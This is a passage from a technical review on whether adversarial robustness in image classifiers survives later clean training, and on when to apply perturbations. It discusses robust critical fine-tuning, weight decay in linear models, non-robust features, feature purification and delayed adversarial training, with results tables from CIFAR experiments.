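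The training procedure also limits what the comparison can show. Shafahi and colleagues trained only the final layer for the first 10,000 of the 20,000 iterations, then trained the other layers for the remaining 10,000 with the batch-normalisation parameters still fixed. These restrictions on how much the network could change make the near-total loss of robustness in the move from CIFAR-100 more striking, but the good retention on CIFAR-10 less conclusive.

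The rows also differ in data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each picture. The frozen-feature runs used it, but the penalised ones did not, because the stored features belonged to the unaltered pictures. This could account for some of the smaller differences in the table, though probably not for a fall from 17.70% to 0.61%. The learning rate is also uncertain. The main text gives 0.001, reduced after the first phase, while the appendix gives a fixed rate of 0.01. Since the rate controls how far the weights move at each step, anyone repeating the experiment would need to try both.

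### Fine-tuning without the penalty

Another experiment provides the missing comparison, though with a different network. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then trained all its layers on clean CIFAR-10 for ten epochs with no penalty on the features. Clean accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.56%. Robust accuracy, measured as the worst of three runs of ten-step PGD, fell from 53.63% to 52.66%. Retention was about 0.98, assuming a network with no adversarial training would score zero, as such networks did in the other CIFAR-10 experiments.

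This supports the idea that most of the robustness survives a short period of clean training on the same images, even without a penalty, but it does not show that the robustness would last. The learning rate was low, starting at 0.001 and falling to 0.0001 after five epochs. Zhu and colleagues also kept the weights from the epoch with the highest clean test accuracy, which may not have been the last. A few more epochs or a higher learning rate might have removed much more of the robustness.

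### Choosing the least critical layer

Zhu and colleagues used the full fine-tuning run as a comparison for their own method, Robust Critical Fine-Tuning. It tries to recover clean accuracy by changing only the layer that matters least for robustness. To find that layer, they measure how much harm a small change to its weights could do:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2 \le 0.1\lVert\theta_i\rVert_2} R(\theta+\Delta)-R(\theta)$$

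R is the loss on adversarially perturbed images, θ_i is the weights of layer i, and Δ is a change to those weights alone. Module robust criticality (MRC) is the largest rise in that loss from changing the layer's weights by up to a tenth of their overall size. Finding the worst weight change and the worst perturbations together would be slow, so Zhu and colleagues compute the perturbed images once and then take ten gradient-ascent steps on the weights.

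In their ResNet-18, the least critical layer was in the second group. The worst change they found to that layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The most critical layer was in the fourth group, and the worst change they found to it raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, to almost zero.

That ranking conflicts with the one from the single-layer experiments. In the similarly built ResNet of Bakiskan and colleagues, robust accuracy was 31.28% after resetting and retraining the corresponding layer of the second group, and 37.14% after doing the same to the corresponding layer of the fourth. By this test, the second group's layer was the more important of the two, although MRC ranked it least critical. MRC is based on the most harmful small change to a layer's weights, whereas the single-layer experiments discard the weights and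 retrain the layer on clean images. Which layer matters most for robustness therefore depends partly on how the layer is changed.

Once Zhu and colleagues have picked the least critical layer, they train it on clean images for ten epochs and freeze the rest. They then try mixtures of the old and new weights:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{AT}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}$$

The final weights are a mixture of the adversarially trained weights, θ_AT (α = 0), and the fine-tuned weights, θ_FT (α = 1). The chosen α gives the highest clean accuracy among mixtures whose robust accuracy is no more than 0.1 points below that of the adversarially trained network. It was usually between 0.6 and 0.9, so the final network kept most of the change from fine-tuning.

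Across three networks and three datasets, the method raised clean accuracy by 0.48 to 2.53 points and changed robust accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.10 points. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 gained 1.98 points of clean accuracy, while its robust accuracy went from 53.63% to 53.65%.

Robustness is almost fully retained largely because the selection rule excludes any mixture that loses more than 0.1 points. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues also recommend raising the learning rate if the fine-tuned network is still more robust than the original. The informative result is therefore how much clean accuracy the method can recover without losing robustness. That figure may be slightly too high, because Zhu and colleagues used test accuracy to select the weights.

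It is less clear that choosing the right layer makes much difference. Zhu and colleagues compared several choices on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, starting from 81.46% clean accuracy and 53.63% robust accuracy:

| Layers trained on clean images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
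| Two least critical layers | 83.41% | 52.47% |
| Five least critical layers | 83.70% | 52.35% |

Retraining the least critical layer gave the best robust accuracy, but its figures are identical to those of the complete method, which also mixes the weights. The other rows all lost more than 0.1 points, so they cannot have passed the same selection rule. Part of the one-point advantage may therefore come from mixing the weights rather than from choosing the layer. A fair test would apply the same selection rule to every row.

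Fine-tuning a second layer with low criticality as well removed the advantage. Zhu and colleagues explain that they measure each layer while holding the others constant, so two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. The choice of layer mattered far less here than in the experiments that reset weights. Even fine-tuning the most critical layer lowered robustness by only 1.15 points, which suggests that gentle fine-tuning from robust weights usually does much less damage than the worst change that MRC finds.

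### Fine-tuning after pruning

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing some of its weights, and engineers often fine-tune the network afterwards to recover accuracy. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) pruned an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They removed whole filters, the small pattern detectors that make up a convolutional layer, and then trained the remaining network until its accuracy on held-out clean images stopped improving. As they removed more filters, robust accuracy measured after fine-tuning fell much faster than clean accuracy.

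Barsbey and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is itself a source of vulnerability. The widening gap between clean and robust accuracy fits that view, but the gap could also widen because fine-tuning restores clean accuracy more fully than robust accuracy. Comparing each pruned network's robust accuracy immediately before and after fine-tuning would distinguish the two explanations.

Barsbey and colleagues saw the same pattern when the fine-tuning was itself adversarial, so the missing perturbations don't fully explain it. They suggest that making a network compressible causes its layers to stretch a few directions much more than others. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and a perturbation of length 1 in the direction that W stretches most comes out with length σ₁, the largest singular value of W. When σ₁ is much larger than the other singular values, a perturbation in that direction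 can grow large compared with the signal from the picture.

Their most direct evidence for this mechanism comes from small networks with one hidden layer, which they trained with a penalty that encouraged such concentration. Attacks on those networks lined up with the few strongest directions. It is less certain that the same thing happened in the pruned ResNet-18. Either way, we can't attribute all of the robustness lost after pruning and clean fine-tuning to the clean training. An experimenter would need to fine-tune an identically pruned network on perturbed images to see how much of the loss remains.

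## Why clean training erodes robustness in some settings and leaves it in others

A model with only two weights can show both outcomes. After adversarial training, it keeps all its robustness however long clean training continues, unless the clean training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Even a very small penalty eventually removes all the robustness gained from adversarial training.

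### A model with two weights

The model has one training example, the input x = (1, 0.5) with target 1. Its output is w₁ + 0.5w₂, and its loss is the squared difference between the output and the target. Any weights with w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 give zero loss, so clean training has infinitely many solutions.

Adversarial training has only one. If the attack can shift each input value by up to ε = 0.5, it can move the output by 0.5(|w₁| + |w₂|) in whichever direction increases the error. The worst-case loss is therefore:

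$$\left(\,|w_1 + 0.5w_2 - 1| + 0.5\,(|w_1| + |w_2|)\,\right)^2$$

This is smallest at w = (1, 0). The first input value is twice the second, so the model needs the least total weight if it relies on the first value alone, and less total weight means the attack moves the output less. With these weights, the attack can lower the output from 1 to 0.5.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result behind this example. In linear regression with more weights than training examples, adversarial training gives the exact fit with the smallest norm, as long as the budget is below a threshold. In the example, the threshold is 1 and the norm is |w₁| + |w₂|. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) shows that attacks with a separate cap on each input value produce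 sparse solutions, which is why the second weight is exactly zero.

Once the attack stops, the gradient is that of the clean loss, 2(w₁ + 0.5w₂ − 1)x. It is zero at (1, 0) because the model already fits the example, so clean training never moves the weights and the worst-case output stays at 0.5.

Weight decay adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. For a small λ, the minimum is close to (0.8, 0.4), the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares. The attack can now lower the output to 1 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4. A model trained from zero on clean data alone also ends at (0.8, 0.4), even without weight decay, because every gradient step is a multiple of x. The clean-only baseline is therefore also 0.4, so retention falls to zero.

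But the decline is slow. With λ at 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights take about 3,500 steps to move halfway, to (0.9, 0.2), where the worst-case output is 0.45. The clean loss stays close to zero throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the decline.

### Three regimes

What clean training does to earlier robustness depends first on how many solutions the clean objective has.

Suppose the model also has to fit the input (0, 1) with target 0.4. Only the weights (0.8, 0.4) fit both examples, so clean training ends there from any starting point and erases the effect of earlier training. Weight decay has the same effect because it selects one of the many perfect fits. The speed depends on how steeply the loss rises around the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights converged within a few dozen steps with the second example, but weight decay took thousands of steps to move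 them half the distance.

**Many minima without weight decay.** In linear least squares, gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. It changes the weights until the model fits the data but leaves any part of them orthogonal to all of those inputs as it started. If adversarial training had stopped early, at (0.9, 0), clean training on the original example would take the weights to (0.98, 0.04). The worst-case output would rise from 0.45 to 0.49, because the better fit outweighs the small new weight on the fragile input. Clean training can therefore improve performance under attack even when it makes the model rely slightly more on fragile inputs.

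**Logistic loss on separable data.** Classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero. For a linear classifier, the logistic loss on an example with label +1 is log(1 + e^(−w·x)), which keeps falling as the weights grow. If some linear classifier gets every training example right, the data are separable and the weights grow forever. Only their direction affects the predictions. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that from any starting point, the weights after t steps of gradient descent are:

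$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here ŵ points in the max-margin direction, which keeps the closest training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. The remainder ρ(t), which includes the influence of the starting point, stays bounded for almost all datasets, so its effect on the direction fades only because log t keeps growing. The error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it takes roughly the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand.

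The size of the weights when the attack stops makes a large difference. Suppose the two-weight model is a classifier and x = (1, 0.5) has label +1. The largest budget it withstands is (w₁ + 0.5w₂)/(|w₁| + |w₂|), which is 1 for any weights in the direction (1, 0) and 0.83 in the max-margin direction. Running clean training with a learning rate of 0.1 gives:

| Weights when the attack stops | Budget withstood at that point | After 176,000 clean steps | In the limit |
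|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| (10, 0) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

Both classifiers make the same predictions at the start. The one with larger weights has a tiny loss, so its gradients are tiny and the direction of its weights hardly changes. After the same number of clean training steps, it keeps about 92% of the advantage from adversarial training, and the other keeps about 8%.

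Drifting toward the max-margin direction doesn't always reduce robustness. If the budget caps the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the max-margin classifier is the most robust linear classifier, as *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) points out. Adversarial training with that kind of budget converges to the same direction faster than clean training does, with an error that shrinks roughly like 1/√t, according to *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019). With other budgets, such as the cap on each pixel's change, adversarial training generally has a different limit, and clean training slowly moves the classifier away from it.

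The proofs for all three regimes are for linear models. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the max-margin result to linear networks of any depth, but these have no nonlinear steps between layers. Soudry and colleagues warn that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam favour other solutions. The regimes are an analogy for image classifiers. A deep network usually has many sets of weights with nearly the same clean loss, as in the second regime. It is also usually trained with cross-entropy and some weight decay, both of which add a slow drift.

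### Predictive but fragile patterns

In the linear regimes, the model uses its inputs as given, but a deep network also learns which patterns in a picture to use, so clean training might erode robustness by teaching it new ones. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary pictures contain many patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse.

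They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label, and γ-robustly useful if some correlation remains after the worst perturbation within the allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] \ge \rho \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

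A non-robust feature meets the first condition for some positive ρ but not the second for any γ ≥ 0. The second input value in the linear example is borderline because the attack can reduce it from 0.5 to exactly zero.

The clean loss measures only how well a model fits unperturbed data, so clean training can move a model away from a robust solution whenever fragile patterns would lower the loss. The two-weight model already fit its data, so fragile patterns had no loss left to reduce. Robust image classifiers, however, usually have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones, and learning fragile patterns could recover part of the difference.

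To show that such patterns are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training picture until an ordinary network classified it as the next class in the list, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, every new label looked wrong. A new network trained on these pictures still classified 43.7% of the ordinary test pictures correctly. It must have relied on the fragile patterns, because the robust ones would have led it to the wrong class.

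In the opposite experiment, they tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training picture, they started from a different, randomly chosen picture and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps until an adversarially trained network computed nearly the same features for both. They gave the result the training picture's label. A network trained cleanly on this "robust" dataset from random weights was partly robust. A network trained on a control dataset, made the same way but with an ordinary network's features, had no robustness. The budgets below cap the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

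| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Clean, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Clean, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The robustness doesn't seem to come from gradient masking. Ilyas and colleagues attacked with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a Carlini–Wagner loss, and accuracy fell by no more than two points. They got the same results with networks of a different design, so the dataset wasn't just encoding the original network's weights. In a later reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses*, they argue that the robust dataset shows that adversarial examples can't be blamed entirely on the training method.

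But most of the robustness at the larger budget was missing, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found a bigger gap when it repeated the experiment with a cap on the change to each pixel. At 3/255, the network trained on the robust dataset scored 42.2%, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained one. At the standard 8/255, it scored 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network and 0.7% for an ordinary one.

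Crawford and colleagues considered two explanations for the gap: the network might have relearned fragile patterns, or it might have "adversarial bugs", their term for flaws specific to one set of weights. To tell these apart, they trained four more copies from different random starting points. A perturbation that also changes the copies' average output has probably altered a pattern in the data, while one that affects only the attacked network probably exploits a bug. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the robust-dataset network left the copies' output nearly unchanged. The researchers also built another dataset from that network's features, and its images resembled those made from an ordinary network.

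They conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged, because robust features are partly built from non-robust ones and a dataset doesn't determine how a network will process it. This suggests that networks have a strong tendency to learn non-robust features, since they did so even from images designed to exclude them. But all of these networks started from random weights. A network that already has robust features might gain less from learning non-robust ones, and neither experiment tests this.

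The theorems of Ilyas and colleagues cover a much simpler problem, telling apart two Gaussian clouds of points. In that problem, the clean loss has a single best estimate of the clouds' shape, and adversarial training gives a different one. Clean training to convergence would recover the clean estimate regardless of earlier training, as in the unique-minimum regime. For deep networks, the experiments show that the clean loss rewards fragile patterns, but the idea that this reward explains why robustness falls after a switch to clean training is still a conjecture.

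### What feature purification proves

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove in *Feature Purification* that fragile patterns can enter the weights of a nonlinear network. In their model, each input combines about k patterns from a dictionary of d patterns M₁, …, M_d, plus noise, where k is much smaller than d. The label is the sign of a sum of the amounts of each pattern present, weighted by w*. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold.

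With high probability, clean training from random weights gives almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. More data doesn't help, and neither does a penalty on large weights. After training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form, where Θ indicates the order of magnitude:

$$w_i \approx \underbrace{\Theta(1)\,M_j}_{\text{pure feature}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j'\neq j}\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right)w^{\star}_{j'}\,M_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}}$$

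The neuron detects one pattern, M_j, but has also picked up a trace of all the others. An ordinary input contains so few patterns that it hardly activates this dense mixture, so clean accuracy doesn't suffer. A perturbation can contain a little of every pattern, and then the traces add up. Ignoring constants and logarithms, such a perturbation affects the mixture about √d times as strongly, relative to its length, as an ordinary input does, where d is the number of patterns. With 10,000 patterns, that is a factor of about 100.

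The mixture accumulates because adding a small amount of every pattern, in proportion to w*, agrees with the label on average. The gradient of the clean loss therefore always has a component in that direction, and gradient descent follows it even where the mixture would be useless as a classifier by itself.

Adversarial training then removes the mixtures. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that if it starts from the clean-trained network and uses a simple one-step attack, it makes the network almost perfectly robust to every perturbation within the budget. The weights change little relative to their size, so a robust network and a fragile one can have similar weights, and clean training wouldn't have to move them far to undo the gain.

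The theorems cover only clean training followed by adversarial training. Allen-Zhu and Li address a return to clean training only in a remark that, even if every neuron starts as a pure feature, "continuing clean training will still accumulate these small but dense mixtures". The gradient argument makes this plausible, since it doesn't depend on random starting weights. But the remark isn't a numbered theorem, gives no rate, and assumes perfectly pure features, which adversarial training may not produce. If the remark is right, robustness in this model eventually disappears, but that could take anywhere from a few steps to more than anyone would run.

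They adversarially trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, froze its early layers, reset the later ones and trained those on clean images for 50 epochs. Robust accuracy was 0%, whereas Bakiskan and colleagues still found some robustness after resetting the last group of layers. The networks and the type of perturbation budget were different, but it isn't clear why the results differ so much. As in those earlier experiments, the reset discarded the later layers' robust weights before clean training began, so the result doesn't show whether clean training would have spoiled them.

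### Paths between ordinary and robust networks

Another way to study the question is to look at the networks that lie between an ordinary one and a robust one. Mode connectivity is the finding that a curve of low loss often joins two separately trained networks in the space of weights. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied it to adversarial training in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*. They took an ordinary and an adversarially trained VGG network for CIFAR-10, with weights w₁ and w₂, and joined them with a curve:

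$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The bend θ was trained to keep the clean loss low along the whole curve, and nine networks on the curve were then attacked with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The clean loss showed no barrier, but the loss under attack peaked between the two ends.

This hill in the loss under attack doesn't protect a robust network, because clean training never computes that loss. Clean training minimizes the clean loss, which has no barrier along the curve between the robust network and the ordinary one. If anything, the clean loss falls slightly toward the ordinary network, whose clean error is lower. But the experimenters constructed this curve, and clean training from the robust end may not follow it.

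The hill also depends partly on how the researchers chose the networks and the curve. They found a similar hill between two robust networks, but could avoid it by training the curve adversarially. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) attributes most of the hill between two robust networks to the arbitrary order of their neurons, and reports that lining up matching neurons shrinks it greatly. That result concerns pairs of robust networks, so it doesn't account for the hill between a robust network and an ordinary one.

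The networks in a switch experiment are much more closely related, because clean training starts from the robust network's weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that a straight line of low loss can join networks that branch from a shared checkpoint. The natural test is to measure the clean and adversarial losses along the straight line from the robust weights to the retrained ones.

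*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) studies catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a single-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks. Pan saved a ResNet-18 every 100 batches as this happened. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged network stayed robust. Along the straight lines from the averaged weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but 69% to 77% of the robust accuracy was lost.

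By the end of the collapse, the single-step attack no longer had any real effect, so the network was effectively training on clean data. The experiment shows that a deep network can lose most of its robustness within 100 batches while its training loss barely changes. It doesn't show that clean training would do the same after a run without such a collapse, because the failing attack may itself have influenced how the weights moved. Pan's explanation is that the training loss hardly pushes the weights either way along such directions, so they drift. The supporting propositions are informal, and Pan notes that the drift in this kind of training is biased rather than random. A persistent push, such as a reward for fragile patterns, would fit that observation.

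### How far the weights move

If nothing holds the weights at the robust solution, the distance they travel becomes important. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) gives an approximate bound for networks that train against one type of attack after another. Adapted to a later phase of clean training, which moves the weights by Δθ, the underlying approximation is:

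$$\Delta R \;\lesssim\; \nabla R\cdot\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2$$

R is the loss under attack, and λ_max is its largest curvature in any direction. When adversarial training has converged, the gradient ∇R is close to zero and only the second term remains. Halving the distance moved then cuts the upper bound on the increase in R to about a quarter. The approximation holds only near the starting point, and Pan's sudden collapse shows that R can rise steeply further out.

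The weights probably didn't move far when Zhu and colleagues, and Shafahi and colleagues with a light feature penalty, continued training on the same pictures. That may be why most of the robustness survived. New pictures and labels produce larger gradients in new directions, which could explain why much more robustness was lost in the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

These explanations are unproven for deep networks, and they lead to different predictions. If slow drift from weight decay is the main cause, robustness should last much longer without it. If the cause is that clean training rewards reliance on fragile patterns, robustness should fall as clean accuracy rises, with or without weight decay, and successful perturbations should increasingly fool separately trained networks too. An experimenter could check both by running clean training from the same robust checkpoint with and without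 weight decay, and recording robust accuracy and how far the weights move.

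## Applying the perturbations only early or only late in training

If clean training gradually reduces robustness, perturbations should help the final network more when applied late in training than when applied early. Several groups have applied perturbations only in the later part of training, and their networks usually end up about as robust as networks trained with perturbations throughout. Applying perturbations first and then training on clean data would test more directly whether robustness lasts, but no full version of this experiment seems to have been published.

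### Moving the switch within a fixed run

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, describe a version of the switch experiment that fixes the total number of epochs, T, and varies only t, the epoch at which one training method replaces another. Every run starts from the same initial weights, receives the same batches in the same order and uses the same settings. Two runs with different values of t are therefore identical until the earlier switch, so any later difference between them must come from when they switched.

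Because T is fixed, a later switch leaves fewer epochs for the second method. The second method also usually starts at a lower learning rate, since most schedules reduce the rate as training goes on. Both effects make the results below harder to interpret.

### Delayed adversarial training

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, wanted to save computing time by leaving out the perturbations that contribute least. They attacked a fully adversarially trained Wide ResNet with perturbations computed from its own weights at earlier epochs. Perturbations from the first epochs barely affected it, but later ones became much stronger around the first drop in the learning rate.

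Gupta and colleagues inferred that the early perturbations had little influence on the final network. But the network might have resisted them precisely because it had trained on them. Leaving them out is a better test, and this is what delayed adversarial training does: it starts with clean training and switches to PGD when the clean loss levels off. If L_i is the average training loss in epoch i, the switch comes after the first epoch for which:

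$$\left|L_i-\bar L_i\right| \le \frac{D}{100}\,\bar L_i, \qquad \bar L_i=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j=1}^{W}L_{i-j}$$

The loss must be within D% of its average over the previous W epochs. Gupta and colleagues chose D and W by trial and error. They compared the method with full adversarial training in runs of 155 epochs on CIFAR and 80 on MNIST. Each pair of figures below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD. The attack uses the same budget and number of steps as in training (8/255 and ten steps for CIFAR, 0.3 and 40 steps for MNIST).

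| Data and network | Full adversarial training | Delayed adversarial training | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 86.8% / 48.5% | 87.9% / 49.7% | 46.9% |
| The same, stopped early | 87.1% / 49.2% | 87.9% / 53.6% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 75.2% / 41.0% | 74.4% / 41.1% | 45.6% |
| The same, stopped early | 73.2% / 42.3% | 72.2% / 41.6% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.8% / 37.0% | 72.8% / 40.4% | 36.0% |
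| The same, stopped early | 71.0% / 40.6% | 69.9% / 41.1% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 44.2% / 15.2% | 46.6% / 15.2% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 44.7% / 14.2% | 46.7% / 14.2% | 46.2% |
| MNIST, small network | 98.2% / 91.4% | 98.2% / 91.9% | 13.6% |

The delayed method matched or beat full adversarial training on robust accuracy in eight of the nine comparisons. For the Wide ResNet, clean training took 2.2 hours, full adversarial training took 14.7 and the delayed method took 7.8. These times imply that the network trained on clean pictures for more than half the run and switched to adversarial training at around epoch 85.

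Some of the advantage of starting late may come from comparing it with a weak baseline. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that during adversarial training, robust error on test images often starts rising soon after the learning rate drops. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, it was 8.2 percentage points above its lowest value. Full adversarial training therefore often ends with a model much less robust than it was at its best, while a method that starts later has less time to overfit.

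The early-stopped rows partly test whether overfitting explains most of the delayed method's lead. Stopping early cut that lead from 3.4 points to 0.5 on the ResNet-18, which is consistent with overfitting, but increased it from 1.2 points to 4.4 on the Wide ResNet. Gupta and colleagues chose when to stop based on the loss on clean test images, so these rows may not show either method at its most robust.

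The robustness looks real, although it wasn't tested with AutoAttack or a margin loss. Under 100 steps of PGD, the Wide ResNet trained with the delayed method scored 47.4%, compared with 46.5% for full adversarial training. Perturbations made on separately trained copies were weaker than direct attacks, whereas under gradient masking they are often stronger.

### How late the switch can come

Gupta and colleagues found that both clean and robust accuracy were lower when they switched to perturbed images after the learning rate had dropped. They suggest that the network could no longer adapt to those images by then.

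Zhou and colleagues switched from clean to adversarial training much later, at epoch 180, which would leave the last tenth of the 200-epoch schedule they use for Wide ResNets. Robust error fell sharply and matched that of full adversarial training, while clean error rose only slightly. When they varied the share of adversarial epochs, even a small share brought robust error close to the level from full training. The paper plots these results as averages over five runs but doesn't list the values.

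Two differences could explain why the late switch worked here. The budget was 4/255, half the usual one, so the network had less to learn. The learning rate was probably also higher. Gupta and colleagues started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten after epochs 100, 105 and 150, so it was at most 0.001 from epoch 106. The Wide ResNet schedule of Zhou and colleagues also starts at 0.1 but divides the rate by five at epochs 60 and 120, with no later drops, so the rate would still have been 0.004 at epoch 180.

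Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, tested the length of the clean phase at the standard budget of 8/255. They call this phase the ignition phase because they expect it to prepare useful features for the adversarial training that follows. With 100 epochs in total, the results on one network were:

| Clean epochs at the start | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 40.13% |
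| 10 | 68.41% | 40.42% |
| 20 | 68.41% | 40.17% |
| 30 | 68.14% | 40.13% |
| 40 | 67.14% | 39.11% |
| 50 | 64.02% | 36.8% |
| 60 | 62.1% | 35.06% |

The first 30 epochs of perturbations were unnecessary, but a longer clean phase reduced both robustness and clean accuracy. The adversarial phase was probably too short or its learning rate too low. The rate followed a cosine curve from 0.001 to zero, so switching to adversarial training at epoch 60 left 40 epochs starting at about 0.00035. If the network had simply kept accurate but fragile patterns from its clean phase, clean accuracy should have stayed high.

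In the main comparison, training without perturbations for the first 20 epochs cut training time by about 17%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, while accuracy under AutoAttack barely changed, from 36.23% to 36.21%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 16.63% to 16.23%. These baselines are weak. Even the old CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% under AutoAttack, so it isn't certain that a stronger training recipe would lose as little robustness from the same delay.

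Robustness rose quickly after the switch, mostly within about five epochs for convolutional networks and ten for a vision transformer. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that clean training has already separated the classes, so the network only has to make existing features more robust. They support this with an error bound that includes how far the training distribution shifts over time, and they argue that the ignition phase makes this shift smaller in feature space. This last claim is a conjecture, and the layer measurements of Bakiskan and colleagues are evidence against it, since perturbations grew much more when passing through an ordinary network than through a robust one.

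### Weaker perturbations at the start

Early perturbations may also do some harm. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, using a single-step attack for the first 20 and ten-step PGD for the rest. The final network was more robust than one trained with ten-step PGD throughout.

They explain this using a measure of how completely an attack has solved the inner maximisation. For a perturbed picture xᵏ made from the original x⁰, it is:

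$$c(x^k)=\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\;\nabla_x L\rangle$$

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss at xᵏ. The first term is the largest increase in loss, estimated from this gradient, for any perturbation within the budget, and the second is the part that the current perturbation already accounts for. A value of zero means that, based on the gradient, no further change to the perturbation would help the attack. The value for PGD was closer to zero early in training than later. The paper takes this as a sign that the network overfits to strong perturbations early on.

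They therefore used a "dynamic" schedule that stops each attack once c falls below a threshold. For CIFAR-10, the threshold starts at 0.5 and decreases steadily to zero by epoch 100. They compared this schedule with standard adversarial training and with an older curriculum method, which starts without perturbations and gradually adds PGD steps.

| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner loss |
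|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer | Standard | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight-layer | Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Eight-layer | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide ResNet | Standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide ResNet | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The dynamic schedule gained two to three points under PGD-20, but less than one point under the Carlini–Wagner loss. Under that loss, the curriculum method was less robust than standard training, by more than four points on the Wide ResNet. Starting with weaker perturbations can therefore help, but the benefit is small under the Carlini–Wagner loss and depends on how the perturbations increase.

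The harm from early perturbations is much clearer when an ordinary pretrained network has to learn a new task. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned such networks for 50 epochs and found that a fixed budget delayed learning. At 4/255, validation accuracy for Swin first rose above 5% at around epoch 10 on everyday objects, epoch 25 on cars and only after epoch 30 on aircraft. Their alternative, epsilon-scheduling, sets the budget at epoch t to a fraction α(t) of its final value:

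$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-12}{25} & 12\le t<37\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge 37\end{cases}$$

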